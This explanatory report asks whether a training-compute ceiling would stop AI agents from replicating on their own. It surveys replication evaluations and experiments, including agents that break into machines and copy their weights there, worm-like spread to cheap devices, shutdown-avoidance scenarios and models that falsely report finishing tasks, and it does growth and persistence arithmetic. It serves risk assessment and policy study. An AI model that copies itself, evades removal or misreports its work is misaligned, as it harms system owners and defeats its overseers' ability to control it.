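# Agent Scaffolding, Post-Training and Autonomous Replication Under a Training-Compute Ceiling

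## What must an AI system do to replicate on its own, and what would a compute ceiling fix?

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, run copies of itself on new machines, stay in operation and cope with new obstacles without human help. A training-compute ceiling forbids training a model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. One reason to want such a ceiling, presumably by international agreement, is to keep AI systems below the level at which ARA becomes possible. But a ceiling limits only the making of a model, and people keep extending a model's abilities long after that. The safety a ceiling provides therefore depends on how much they can improve a capped model, meaning one trained within the ceiling.

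In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 70B (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to download online. If a treaty had capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP that month, the model would have been legal, since by the usual estimate Meta used about 63% of that amount to train it. Over the next three years, programmers could write better tools for the model and better software for feeding the results of its actions back to it. Companies could let it attempt a problem twenty times instead of once and keep the best answer. Hobbyists could train the weights a little further on records of successful work. Nobody would have repeated the original run, so an inspector who checked only that run would find the same thing in July 2027 as in July 2024, even though the agent that people could build around the model by then may be a good deal more capable.

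### Where the idea of ARA comes from

The term was introduced in 2023 by ARC Evals, now called METR, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) used it for a cluster of capabilities: acquiring resources, making copies, and adapting to new challenges outside the laboratory. They worried that nobody could put an upper limit on the damage, because an agent that earned money, bought computers, ran more copies of itself and improved itself would have no obvious stopping point.

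ARC Evals built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks. These included finding two people who had joined a company in the past six months, with their email addresses, and counting the dogs in an image stored on a server. Among the hardest was a phishing exercise against a student who had volunteered as the target, and the evaluators let no message leave their organisation. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on the harder ones. The group concluded in its announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, that casual users of the two models were unlikely to be able to build dangerous autonomous agents.

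Readers of that announcement objected almost at once. One gave the dog-counting task to ordinary ChatGPT, passed back only the error messages from the script it wrote, and got reasonable counts. He argued that the evaluators had tested whether their own agent could do the task, when they needed to know whether any agent could. That second question matters most for a ceiling. ARC Evals replied that it had never claimed GPT-4 could not count dogs. It had sampled each agent only once, and better agents were almost certainly possible. It added that completing a task end to end is much harder than completing its pieces. In earlier versions of the tests, its staff had fixed small problems for the agents, and when they stopped, agents that had come close failed because of very small errors. Both sides seem to have had good reason to test what they did. The reader's success was not autonomous, because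 he had to pass the errors back himself, but that is about the easiest job to automate. Kinniment and colleagues warned that fine-tuning, better software and better tools could all take the same models further than their agents went.

The twelve tasks covered only some of what ARA involves, so passing them would not have shown that an agent was capable of it. In the same year, a researcher at ARC Evals, writing in a personal capacity, tried to define the threshold. The system starts in an unmonitored data centre with a machine to work on, an internet connection, some money, and a copy of its own weights and software. To cross the threshold, it must be able to pay for and set up replicas of itself, each with roughly the same starting resources, and it must plausibly be able to survive attempts to shut it down. It must also earn more than it spends on its own upkeep and handle changes that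 might occur over a year, such as a website closing or a bank tightening its checks, but not changes as drastic as society reorganising itself to keep bots out.

Two features of this threshold matter for a compute ceiling. First, it applies to a whole system, including fine-tuning and surrounding software, so we cannot tell from training compute alone whether a given model meets it. Second, the system already has its own weights at the start. Kinniment and colleagues likewise did not require an agent to escape from its developer with the weights.

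### Four abilities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later broke replication into parts that it could test separately, in a suite called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists them as obtaining weights, obtaining compute, replicating onto that compute and persisting there. Most later work on the subject uses these four abilities, but widens "obtaining compute" to "obtaining resources", which also covers money.

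Obtaining resources means getting money and then machines to run on. AISI's tasks for this include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. An agent could also take over machines without paying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) includes this route in its definition, which requires an agent to break into a target before copying anything onto it. The two routes require different skills, so a model could be good at breaking into machines even if it is hopeless at freelance work.

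How hard it is for an agent to obtain the weights depends mostly on who holds them. The agent has to steal them if a company keeps them on guarded servers, but can simply download them if the model is open-weight, like Llama 3.1 70B.

Starting a copy means moving the weights and the surrounding software to a new machine and getting the model to produce output there. The hardware needed depends heavily on the model's size. At two bytes per weight, Meta's 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes. The chips Meta trained it on hold 80 gigabytes each, so the agent has to split the model across at least two of them or compress it. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits easily on one.

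Persisting means that the copy keeps running. It must survive restarts, keep its access, pay its bills, and evade anyone trying to remove it. AISI found that models did best at the early steps and worst at the last two, starting copies and persisting.

Adaptation is not one of the four because an agent needs it in all of them. It also distinguishes ARA from plain self-replication, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines as deploying a working replica (weights, application code and runtime environment) onto other machines without human supervision. An agent could do that on a computer cluster that somebody else pays for, without earning any money or meeting any obstacles, and still be far short of ARA.

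### Which stages a ceiling reaches

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by a large international group of experts, describes the stages in which an agent gets its abilities. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples, usually text, and the model learns to predict them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining is expensive and hard to hide, and it is the stage that people who propose compute ceilings mainly have in mind.

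Post-training comes next and changes the weights again. The developer may fine-tune the model on examples of good work in one field, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage requires a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. Other people can also do it if they have the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

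A scaffold is the software that turns a language model, which on its own only takes in and puts out text, into an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a scaffold adds, in which the model produces a plan, the software carries out an action, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The paper uses "harness" for the program that runs this loop and "scaffold" for the extra tools and memory around it. Most writers use the two words interchangeably, and "scaffold" in the wide sense covers both. Building a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights and uses almost no compute.

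Finally, run-time compute is the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. An operator can increase it by letting the model write longer chains of reasoning, make many attempts, or work for days instead of minutes.

A ceiling on training compute limits pretraining but not scaffolds or run-time compute, and it limits post-training only if its drafters include it. This gap could be large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more training data. But the recent improvements were made without a ceiling, on models pretrained with a lot of compute, so the same methods might not do as much for a capped model.

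### Counting the operations

To say whether a model falls under a ceiling, somebody has to count. Nobody needs to meter the chips to get a decent figure, because training compute follows closely from two numbers that developers often publish:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters (the weights used to process each piece of text) and D the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes 2, a multiplication and an addition. Passing the error back through the network and working out how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and it covers a single training run, not the failed or experimental runs before it.

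*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calls this the standard approximation, and it agrees well with published figures. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) gives 6.88 × 10^23 FLOP for a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, close to the formula's 6.8 × 10^23.

For Llama 3.1 70B, N is 70 billion. Meta gives the token count as "15T+", so 15 trillion is slightly low. Then

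C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The run used about six times the compute that a ceiling of 10^24 would have allowed, but a ceiling of 10^25 would have permitted it. The other Llama 3.1 models fall on either side, and the table also includes Trinity Large, which has a different design.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Under 10^24? | Under 10^25? |
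|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | no | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | no | no |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion of 400 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | no | yes |

The figure for the largest Llama matches the training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. Meta's reported chip time, 39.3 million hours for the three Llama models together, allows a second check. Dividing their combined 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP by that time gives about 3.2 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the chip's peak speed. That is a believable rate for a large training run, and an inspector could use the same calculation to catch a false declaration.

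N has to be the *active* parameters because a mixture-of-experts model such as Trinity Large sends each token through only a small part of the network. Putting all 400 billion of Trinity Large's parameters into the formula would give 4 × 10^25, which is thirty times too high and would wrongly place the model above both ceilings.

A ceiling also fixes only the product of N and D, so the developer can still choose between a large model trained on less data and a small one trained on more. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated which split gives the best model for a given amount of compute. By one of their estimates, the optimal training compute for a 67-billion-parameter model is about a ninth of what Meta used for its 70-billion-parameter one, so Meta could have trained a much larger model with the same compute. But a smaller model trained on more data takes less compute to run and is easier to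 copy. In that one respect, it is better suited to replication than a larger model trained with the same compute.

### What counts as training

If the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP and covers all training that ever changes the weights, Llama 3.1 70B has 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP left after pretraining, enough by the same formula for nearly 9 trillion more tokens of training. Only a very large reinforcement-learning effort would reach that limit. If the ceiling covers pretraining alone, it doesn't limit fine-tuning or reinforcement learning at all.

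Even the broad version needs careful drafting. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and doesn't change the weights. Those operations look exactly like ordinary use. A rule that leaves them out will undercount training compute, but including them requires a way to tell training from ordinary use.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, raises a similar difficulty. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, Willison welcomed the freedom to use the model's output to improve other models without wondering whether this was allowed. Under a ceiling of 10^25 operations, the 405-billion-parameter version would be illegal to train but might already exist, and a developer could use it to train a model that stays under the ceiling. Counting only the operations used to train the second model would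 miss most of the computation behind what it learned. Once the weights are public, many people may also each add a little training to a version that someone else has already trained further, and no single person may know the model's total training computation.

### Two meanings of "fixed model"

People who argue about ceilings often say that the model is fixed and only its surroundings improve. They can mean two things by it.

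A model is fixed in the strict sense when its weights are frozen, so any gain has to come from the scaffold or from run-time compute. For example, in AISI's tests of hacking skill, two weeks of concentrated work on an agent's tools, instructions and structure produced a scaffold that beat the previous best one on the same base model.

In the loose sense, a model is "fixed" once the expensive pretraining run is over and won't be repeated, even though fine-tuning and reinforcement learning still change the weights. The 2023 tests at ARC Evals also include an example of this. The group tested an early version of GPT-4 and the released version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further to make it more helpful and less harmful. The released version completed three more of the twelve tasks, though nobody had trained it for replication. This is thin evidence because the difference is small and each task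 was attempted only once, so some of it may be luck. Still, GPT-4 would count as one fixed model that got better at the tasks in the loose sense, but as two models if "fixed" means frozen weights.

Which meaning applies in practice depends on the user's access to the model. A customer who can reach a model only through a company's servers, with no option to fine-tune it, has to work with frozen weights, while anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B can continue training it.

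The distinction also matters for adaptation over the three years. Llama 3.1's pretraining data stops at December 2023, so by July 2027 frozen weights would contain nothing about the preceding three and a half years. That gap is much longer than the one year of change in the ARC Evals threshold. A scaffold can fill part of it by letting the model search the web and read current documentation. Further training can add newer knowledge and behaviors to the weights themselves, using a small fraction of the compute that pretraining required.

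No limit on training compute, however broadly worded, can restrict gains made with frozen weights. A rule that counts post-training can restrict gains from further training, provided that they take enough compute to show up in the count.

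## How close have models trained with modest compute come to replicating in tests?

Llama 3.1 70B, which a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have permitted in July 2024, made working copies of itself in a laboratory later that year. In an experiment published on 9 December, researchers at Fudan University in China gave it and a similar Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-72B, off-the-shelf graphics processors and an instruction to replicate. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that the Llama model produced a separate, functioning replica in five of ten trials and the Qwen model in nine of ten, with no human help during the runs.

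So a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would not have prevented models from copying themselves, at least in the narrow sense of the Fudan test. The researchers gave the models access to their own weights and a machine that somebody else paid for, and nobody tried to remove the copies. Results were more mixed in later tests, which required models to get onto other machines by themselves or to work with much worse hardware.

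### Copying onto hardware that the researchers supply

The Fudan scaffold consisted of tools for operating the computer, standing instructions, and a component that helped the model plan. In most runs the model explored the machine to find out what it was made of and how it was running. It then wrote a plan and carried it out, changing the plan when something went wrong. The task took roughly thirty steps, mostly writing code and typing commands, which language models do well. The model copied itself from one filesystem to another that no one was defending.

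The models had to deal with unscripted obstacles, such as missing files and software conflicts. According to Live Science, they often shut down other programs that were in the way, restarted the system to clear hardware errors, or searched the machine for information that might help. This behavior worried the researchers. It is the only sign of adaptation in the test, and a modest one, since system administrators face problems like these every week.

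The team also tried two more elaborate scenarios. In one, the model had to detect that someone was about to shut it down and copy itself first. In the other, it had to pass on the instruction to replicate, so that each copy would make another. The models' success rates in these scenarios are less clear.

With only ten trials, a model that succeeds in five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so the difference between Llama and Qwen may be luck. But even 20% is well above zero. The result surprised people because Google and OpenAI had recently tested their own models and reported that the models were far from replicating.

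Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as replication. AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, includes a harder version of the Fudan task. The agent has to install copies of itself across a network of machines, with the weights and agent software running on each, and the copies must be able to do the same. The frontier models AISI tested struggled with it. The Fudan task was probably just much easier, since it would be very odd if Fudan's models were better at replication than the strongest commercial systems of the following spring.

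AISI built RepliBench using fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. It started with replication as a whole, split it into the four abilities, and kept splitting until each piece was small enough to test. Black, Stickland and colleagues report 86 tasks in 20 families, each family covering one skill at several levels of difficulty. The agents worked in a sealed environment that simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, where possible.

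The best of the seven models AISI tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variants counted. These are "pass@10" scores, which means that the agent gets ten attempts at a task and one success is enough. That is a generous way to score. If the attempts are independent, an agent needs to succeed only about 7% of the time to have an even chance of one success in ten:

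1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5

Whether allowing ten attempts is too generous depends on the task. An agent can try to start a server ten times without much harm, but a bank that catches it using a forged identity document will probably not let it try again.

AISI concluded from the design that a model that fails at even one part probably can't replicate, but that a model that can do all of them might still fail to put them together. The first claim holds only if the agent needs every part. An agent that breaks into computers, for example, doesn't need to rent them, so it doesn't need to pass a bank's identity check.

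### Getting hold of a machine

Models did best on the parts of RepliBench with a well-defined interface. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, choose a machine of a suitable size and pay in cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, though whether an agent could earn enough to cover its costs is a separate question. They failed completely at the identity check needed to use ordinary financial services, which required a photograph of a made-up identity card and a matching selfie. Several models tried to draw the card from scratch with a few lines of code, and the results were not convincing. AISI expected performance on this task to improve quickly, because better image generators had come out after its tests.

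The models also struggled to steal weights from behind realistic defences. That failure doesn't matter for a capped model that is open-weight.

An agent that can't rent a machine may be able to take one over. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. Its researchers placed an agent in a controlled network and told it to break into another computer through a flaw in a web application and start a copy there. The copy had to include model weights, the harness and the original prompt, so that it could attack the next machine. The targets had deliberate flaws of four common types. In some runs, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the agent created a second agent, gave it the login details the first had found, and left it to do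 the copying.

The results, including those for older models in the paper's abstract, were as follows.

| Model running the agent | Attempts that ended in a working copy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

Most of the coverage was about the jump between the two Claude models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* puts it at 6% to 81% in one year. For a compute ceiling, the result for Qwen3.6-27B matters more. This open-weight model runs on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and it did as well as GPT-5.4 and much better than the best closed models of the year before. It also beat Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is more than four times its size. This is less surprising given that the larger model uses only 10 billion of its parameters for each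 token (the "A10B" in its name), while the smaller one uses all 27 billion.

The 81% needs careful interpretation because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights on their own servers, so the agents running on their models installed Qwen's weights on the target instead. Only the Qwen agents copied the model they were running on. When an Opus agent succeeds, the new agent runs on Qwen, and its own break-in attempts presumably succeed at Qwen's rate.

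How far a chain like this would spread depends on how many attempts each copy gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a copy can make k attempts before someone removes it, it leaves pk copies on average, and the population grows only if pk is greater than 1. At 33% a copy needs more than three attempts to replace itself, while at 6% it needs about seventeen. This assumes that targets are equally hard and attempts are independent, which won't hold in real networks. Still, the population can grow even with a success rate well below 100% if failed attempts go unnoticed.

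Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist who was not involved in the study, was more sceptical of the test. In comments to The Guardian, relayed by Futurism, he accepted that this was probably the first time a model had exploited a flaw to copy itself to a new server. But he compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the result might be much less frightening at a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He also pointed out that ordinary malware has copied itself for decades, and that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would be very noticeable.

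His first objection seems right, and Palisade's results don't address it. The objection about size is weaker for small models. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes, and compression would reduce that. The agent also doesn't have to send the weights from one victim to the next, since each new machine could download them from a public website. That would still be a large download, but it would look less like an intruder moving through a company's network. Many machines also have no one monitoring their traffic.

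Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, said that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents to automate familiar attacks. The two concerns overlap, because a criminal could start an agent by supplying the money, the first machine and the weights, and then lose control of it or stop caring what it does.

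### Running on cheap hardware

Palisade's copies needed data-centre chips, and there are far fewer poorly secured ones than there are poorly secured televisions. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, about malware that would carry a model's weights and set up the software to run them on each device it reached. Anthropic tested the parts of this process separately.

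In one experiment with unfamiliar hardware, Qwen3.5-9B set up an inference server (the program that runs a model and returns its output) on eight of nine types of machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The machines ranged from Nvidia's tiny Jetson boards to Apple computers and data-centre chips from Google and AMD. This ability would distinguish an AI worm from conventional malware, which usually works only on the systems its programmers had in mind.

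In another experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran one model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across all of them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and held a piece of the model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. Anthropic estimated from this that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on a new machine, and Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. The boxes were on the same local network, and boxes in different homes would take longer to pass data to each other.

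The third experiment tested the chain of replication itself. The Russian technology site ixbt, in *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), lists its four stages as scanning the network, gaining access, installing the AI software on the new device, and spreading from there. The researchers removed the difficulty of gaining access, on the grounds that earlier work had shown small models could break in. They set up eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud, each with a debugging port that anyone could use without a password, and placed an agent on one.

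GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not run on any of them. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B on each device. The agent software spread, but GLM-5.2 still made the decisions, so switching off its server would have stopped the whole process.

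No other open-weight model completed the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2. The researchers had given the smaller models a way to ask a larger one for help, but the smaller models made no effective use of it. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, which carries Reuters' report, says that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but had trouble completing them all.

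We should expect this when small errors compound. A model that gets each of four stages right 90% of the time will complete all four about 66% of the time, and will do so for eight devices in a row in about 3% of runs. A better scaffold could raise these odds considerably by checking the work and trying again, so the small models' failure here doesn't show that they lack an ability that only GLM-5.2 has.

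Several critics thought Anthropic had made too much of these results. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reproduces a post by Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, who objected that the network was simulated, that ports were left open on purpose, and that the capable model ran on separate servers. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that running a model on cheap televisions was technically interesting but not in itself a major threat. He also suspected some exaggeration, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*.

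Anthropic had conceded part of this in advance, calling its result an "upper bound on real-world success", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). The remaining dispute is whether results from separate experiments can fairly be combined. Palisade showed that a 27-billion-parameter model can break into weak targets and start a copy, and Anthropic showed that a model of nearly that size can run, barely, on television boxes. But the boxes would take days to do work that Palisade's agent did on an A100, and nobody has tested the break-in and running on the boxes together.

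### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic also forecast that a model of about 30 billion parameters would reach the level that the replication chain requires at the end of 2026. It based this on how quickly models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Reuters adds that the company expected small replicators carrying their own weights to follow soon afterwards. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a swarm of them in six to twelve months and put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

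The company published the forecast only eleven weeks before the deadline it had set, and in its October tests no small model had finished the chain alone. A model of 30 billion parameters or fewer would fulfil the first part of the forecast if it reached all eight devices without GLM-5.2's help. To fulfil the second part, it would also have to run on the devices it reached and get into ones whose owners had closed the port.

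The trend is also weak evidence for such a precise date. Only one of the open-weight models, GLM-5.2, finished the chain, so the level required lies between that model and the best one that failed, and that gap may be wide. A general index may also be a poor guide to whether a model can avoid small mistakes over a long task. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Reuters that people should treat the scenario as a possibility, not a firm prediction. She thought that recent progress justified studying it but that its probability was unknown.

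The forecast holds model size constant, but not training compute. Developers can improve a 30-billion-parameter model by training it on more data, which a compute ceiling would limit, or by using better methods, which it wouldn't. If much of the past trend came from more data, the trend would slow under a strict ceiling.

Anthropic used Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, to illustrate what a swarm could amount to if one appeared. At 15 devices per copy, a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with the combined speed of roughly 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Tom's Hardware found this unimpressive, and calculated that setting up two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of an agent's time.

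The 40-chip figure is a fair argument against seeing a swarm as a rival data centre. It is less reassuring about damage, since a botnet can do harm through its access to millions of home devices. The 6,300 years is a total across all the copies, which would be working at the same time. If every copy set up one more in 28 hours, one copy would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. At 150 hours per doubling, this would take a little over four months. Both estimates assume an endless supply of open devices and no one removing the copies, so real growth would be slower. Anthropic itself spoke of a doubling time of days.

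### How much training compute did these models use?

The table below gives each model's training compute, calculated with the formula C = 6ND. The figures for the two Llama models use Meta's published token count. The others assume that the developer used the same 15 trillion tokens, so they are rough estimates. The next two columns give the number of tokens at which each model would reach a ceiling of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, so anyone who knows the true count can see which side a model falls on. A ceiling of 10^26 would allow ten times as many tokens as one of 10^25.

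| Model | Active parameters | Estimated FLOP | Reaches 10^24 at | Reaches 10^25 at | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 4 billion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 42 trillion | 417 trillion | Ran on 15 television boxes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 21 trillion | 208 trillion | Installed by GLM-5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 8.1 × 10^23 | 19 trillion | 185 trillion | Set up a server on 8 of 9 hardware types |
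| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 9.0 × 10^23 | 17 trillion | 167 trillion | Broke in and copied itself in 6–19% of attempts |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 6.2 trillion | 62 trillion | Broke in and copied itself in 33% of attempts |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 trillion | 24 trillion | Copied itself in 5 of 10 trials |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 6.5 × 10^24 | 2.3 trillion | 23 trillion | Copied itself in 9 of 10 trials |
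| GLM-5.2 | at most 744 billion | at most 6.7 × 10^25 | 0.2 trillion or more | 2.2 trillion or more | Reached all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials, hosted elsewhere |

The compute estimates for the newer models could easily be too low, since developers have tended to use more data over time. This hardly matters for a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, because Alibaba would have had to train Qwen3.6-27B on 62 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta used, to exceed it. Qwen3.6-27B, which did best among the open models in Palisade's test, would therefore very probably have been legal.

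It is less clear whether GLM-5.2 would be legal under a ceiling of 10^25. The table's estimate assumes that the model uses all of its parameters for every token. If it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of them, the estimate falls to 6.7 × 10^24, and it too would be legal. Even on the higher estimate, it would be legal under a ceiling of 10^26, as would every other open-weight model in the table. GLM-5.2 would exceed that ceiling only if it uses all of its parameters for every token and Z.ai trained it on more than 22 trillion tokens.

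A ceiling of 10^24 would have had much more effect, ruling out Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and also Qwen3.6-27B if Alibaba used more than about 6 trillion tokens. The remaining models mostly managed only single steps. I would not put much weight on this division, because the groups gave different tasks to different models, and because Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which sometimes broke in and copied itself, is right at the ceiling.

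The counts may also miss some of the computation behind these models. Anthropic says it disrupted large-scale efforts by seven Chinese laboratories to train on Claude's outputs, and Freedom Bunker reports that Alibaba and Z.ai were among the seven. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but if its accusation is true, some of the ability of GLM-5.2 and the Qwen models came from a model whose training compute may have been far above any of these ceilings. That ability would have been harder to acquire if a ceiling had applied to everyone from the beginning.

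Qwen3.6-27B probably took less than half as much training compute as Llama 3.1 70B, and it completed a harder task. The comparison shows how much more a developer could get from the same compute allowance after two years, but it doesn't show how much Llama itself could have improved, because Alibaba trained a new model. Measuring that would require testing Llama 3.1 70B in Palisade's network with the best scaffold and fine-tuning available in 2026.

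### The steps that still fail

The most obvious failure of small models is that they don't complete the full sequence of replication steps without help, although they can install a server on an unfamiliar machine and at least one can break into a weak target. AISI saw similar failures in stronger models. Some submitted incomplete work or stopped early despite instructions not to, and others reported finishing a task when they had done nothing. It seems that better software and further training could reduce these problems.

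In some of AISI's runs, the model was apparently unwilling to do the task. It noticed that it was in a simulation and refused, or left out the parts that seemed unethical. An evaluator who counts this as a lack of ability will think a model is safer than it is, because someone with the weights may be able to train the model to comply.

Hardware is a separate obstacle, because the models that replicate reliably are too big for cheap devices and the models that fit are unreliable and very slow. Better engineering can reduce this problem by making small models more reliable or running larger ones more efficiently. An agent can also avoid it by using conventional code for routine work and calling the model only when something unexpected happens, as Tom's Hardware suggests. It would then need far fewer tokens for each new device.

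We know much less about defended targets. Palisade planted the flaws in its targets and Anthropic left its target unsecured, so we can't tell from either result how often a small model would break into a machine with ordinary protections. No model that AISI tested in 2025 got past identity checks, though AISI did not expect this to last.

Persistence is probably the least solved part of replication. The models in AISI's tests had trouble setting up a deployment that would keep running, even in a sealed environment where no one was hunting for them, as people would outside it. *Anthropic предупреждает* cites Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, which shrank by 92% within 14 days after internet providers isolated infected networks. At a steady rate, that means the number of infected machines halved about every 92 hours. A replicator would have to double faster than that to outgrow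 a similar clean-up. Anthropic's estimated set-up times for Qwen3.5-9B, 28 to 51 hours, are below 92 hours, while its range for Gemma, 71 to 150 hours, extends both below and above it. But these estimates leave out the time needed to find and enter each device, and they assume that the set-up works.

Defenders might also plant instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping it follows them. This may not work well against the best open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, found that none of the publicly available attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2, although the American closed models it tested resisted for longer when its testers kept refining their attacks.

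None of these experiments came close to testing whether an agent could cope with a year of ordinary change, as specified in the 2023 ARA threshold. The longest chain in Anthropic's study had eight devices, and no one checked a month later whether the copies were still running.

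## How can improvement after training be measured?

A training-compute ceiling is set in operations, but gains from a better scaffold or a round of fine-tuning are measured in test scores. Ten more points on a maths exam and ten more on a set of programming jobs may be improvements of very different sizes, and a treaty negotiator can't tell from either how far a capped model has moved past the limit. Researchers have therefore tried to express these gains in operations, by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same result.

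### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this quantity the compute-equivalent gain. To find it, take a model trained with compute C and record its score on a test. Then apply the technique to a model trained with the same C and record the new score. Finally, estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would reach that new score. Then

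gain = C′ / C

Suppose a new tool let Llama 3.1 8B do as well on some test as the 70B model does without it. Meta used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train the smaller model and 6.3 × 10^24 to train the larger one, so the gain on that test would be about 9. Strictly, the definition also requires that both models were trained as efficiently as possible, so that C and C′ are the least compute that could have produced those scores. Real models rarely meet this condition.

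Finding C′ requires a curve that relates scores to training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains this with a graph of ability against training compute, with compute on the horizontal axis. A better technique shifts the curve to the left because the same ability takes less compute, and the gain is the factor by which the required compute falls.

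On many tests the score rises by roughly a fixed number of points, b, each time training compute grows tenfold. A technique that adds d points then has

gain = 10^(d/b)

Davidson and colleagues used this method on a maths benchmark where about 200 times more training compute had raised the score from 52% to 72%. That is 20 points over 2.3 tenfold steps, so b is about 8.7 points per step. The technique they assessed was training a "verifier", a second model that picks the best of many attempted solutions, by marking every step of a solution instead of only checking the final answer. This added about 8 points, so the gain is 10^(8/8.7), or equivalent to about 8 times more training compute.

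Often there are too few models to draw a curve, so researchers can only put a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues sorted techniques into five kinds. Tool techniques let a model use tools such as a web browser. Prompting changes the model's input text. Scaffolding, in their sense, means programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. Solution choice means generating several answers and picking one. Data techniques produce better fine-tuning data. The table gives examples of each kind. Its last two columns show the extra training as a share of the original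 run, and how many times more each use of the model costs.

| Technique | Kind | Gain, and on what | Extra training | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
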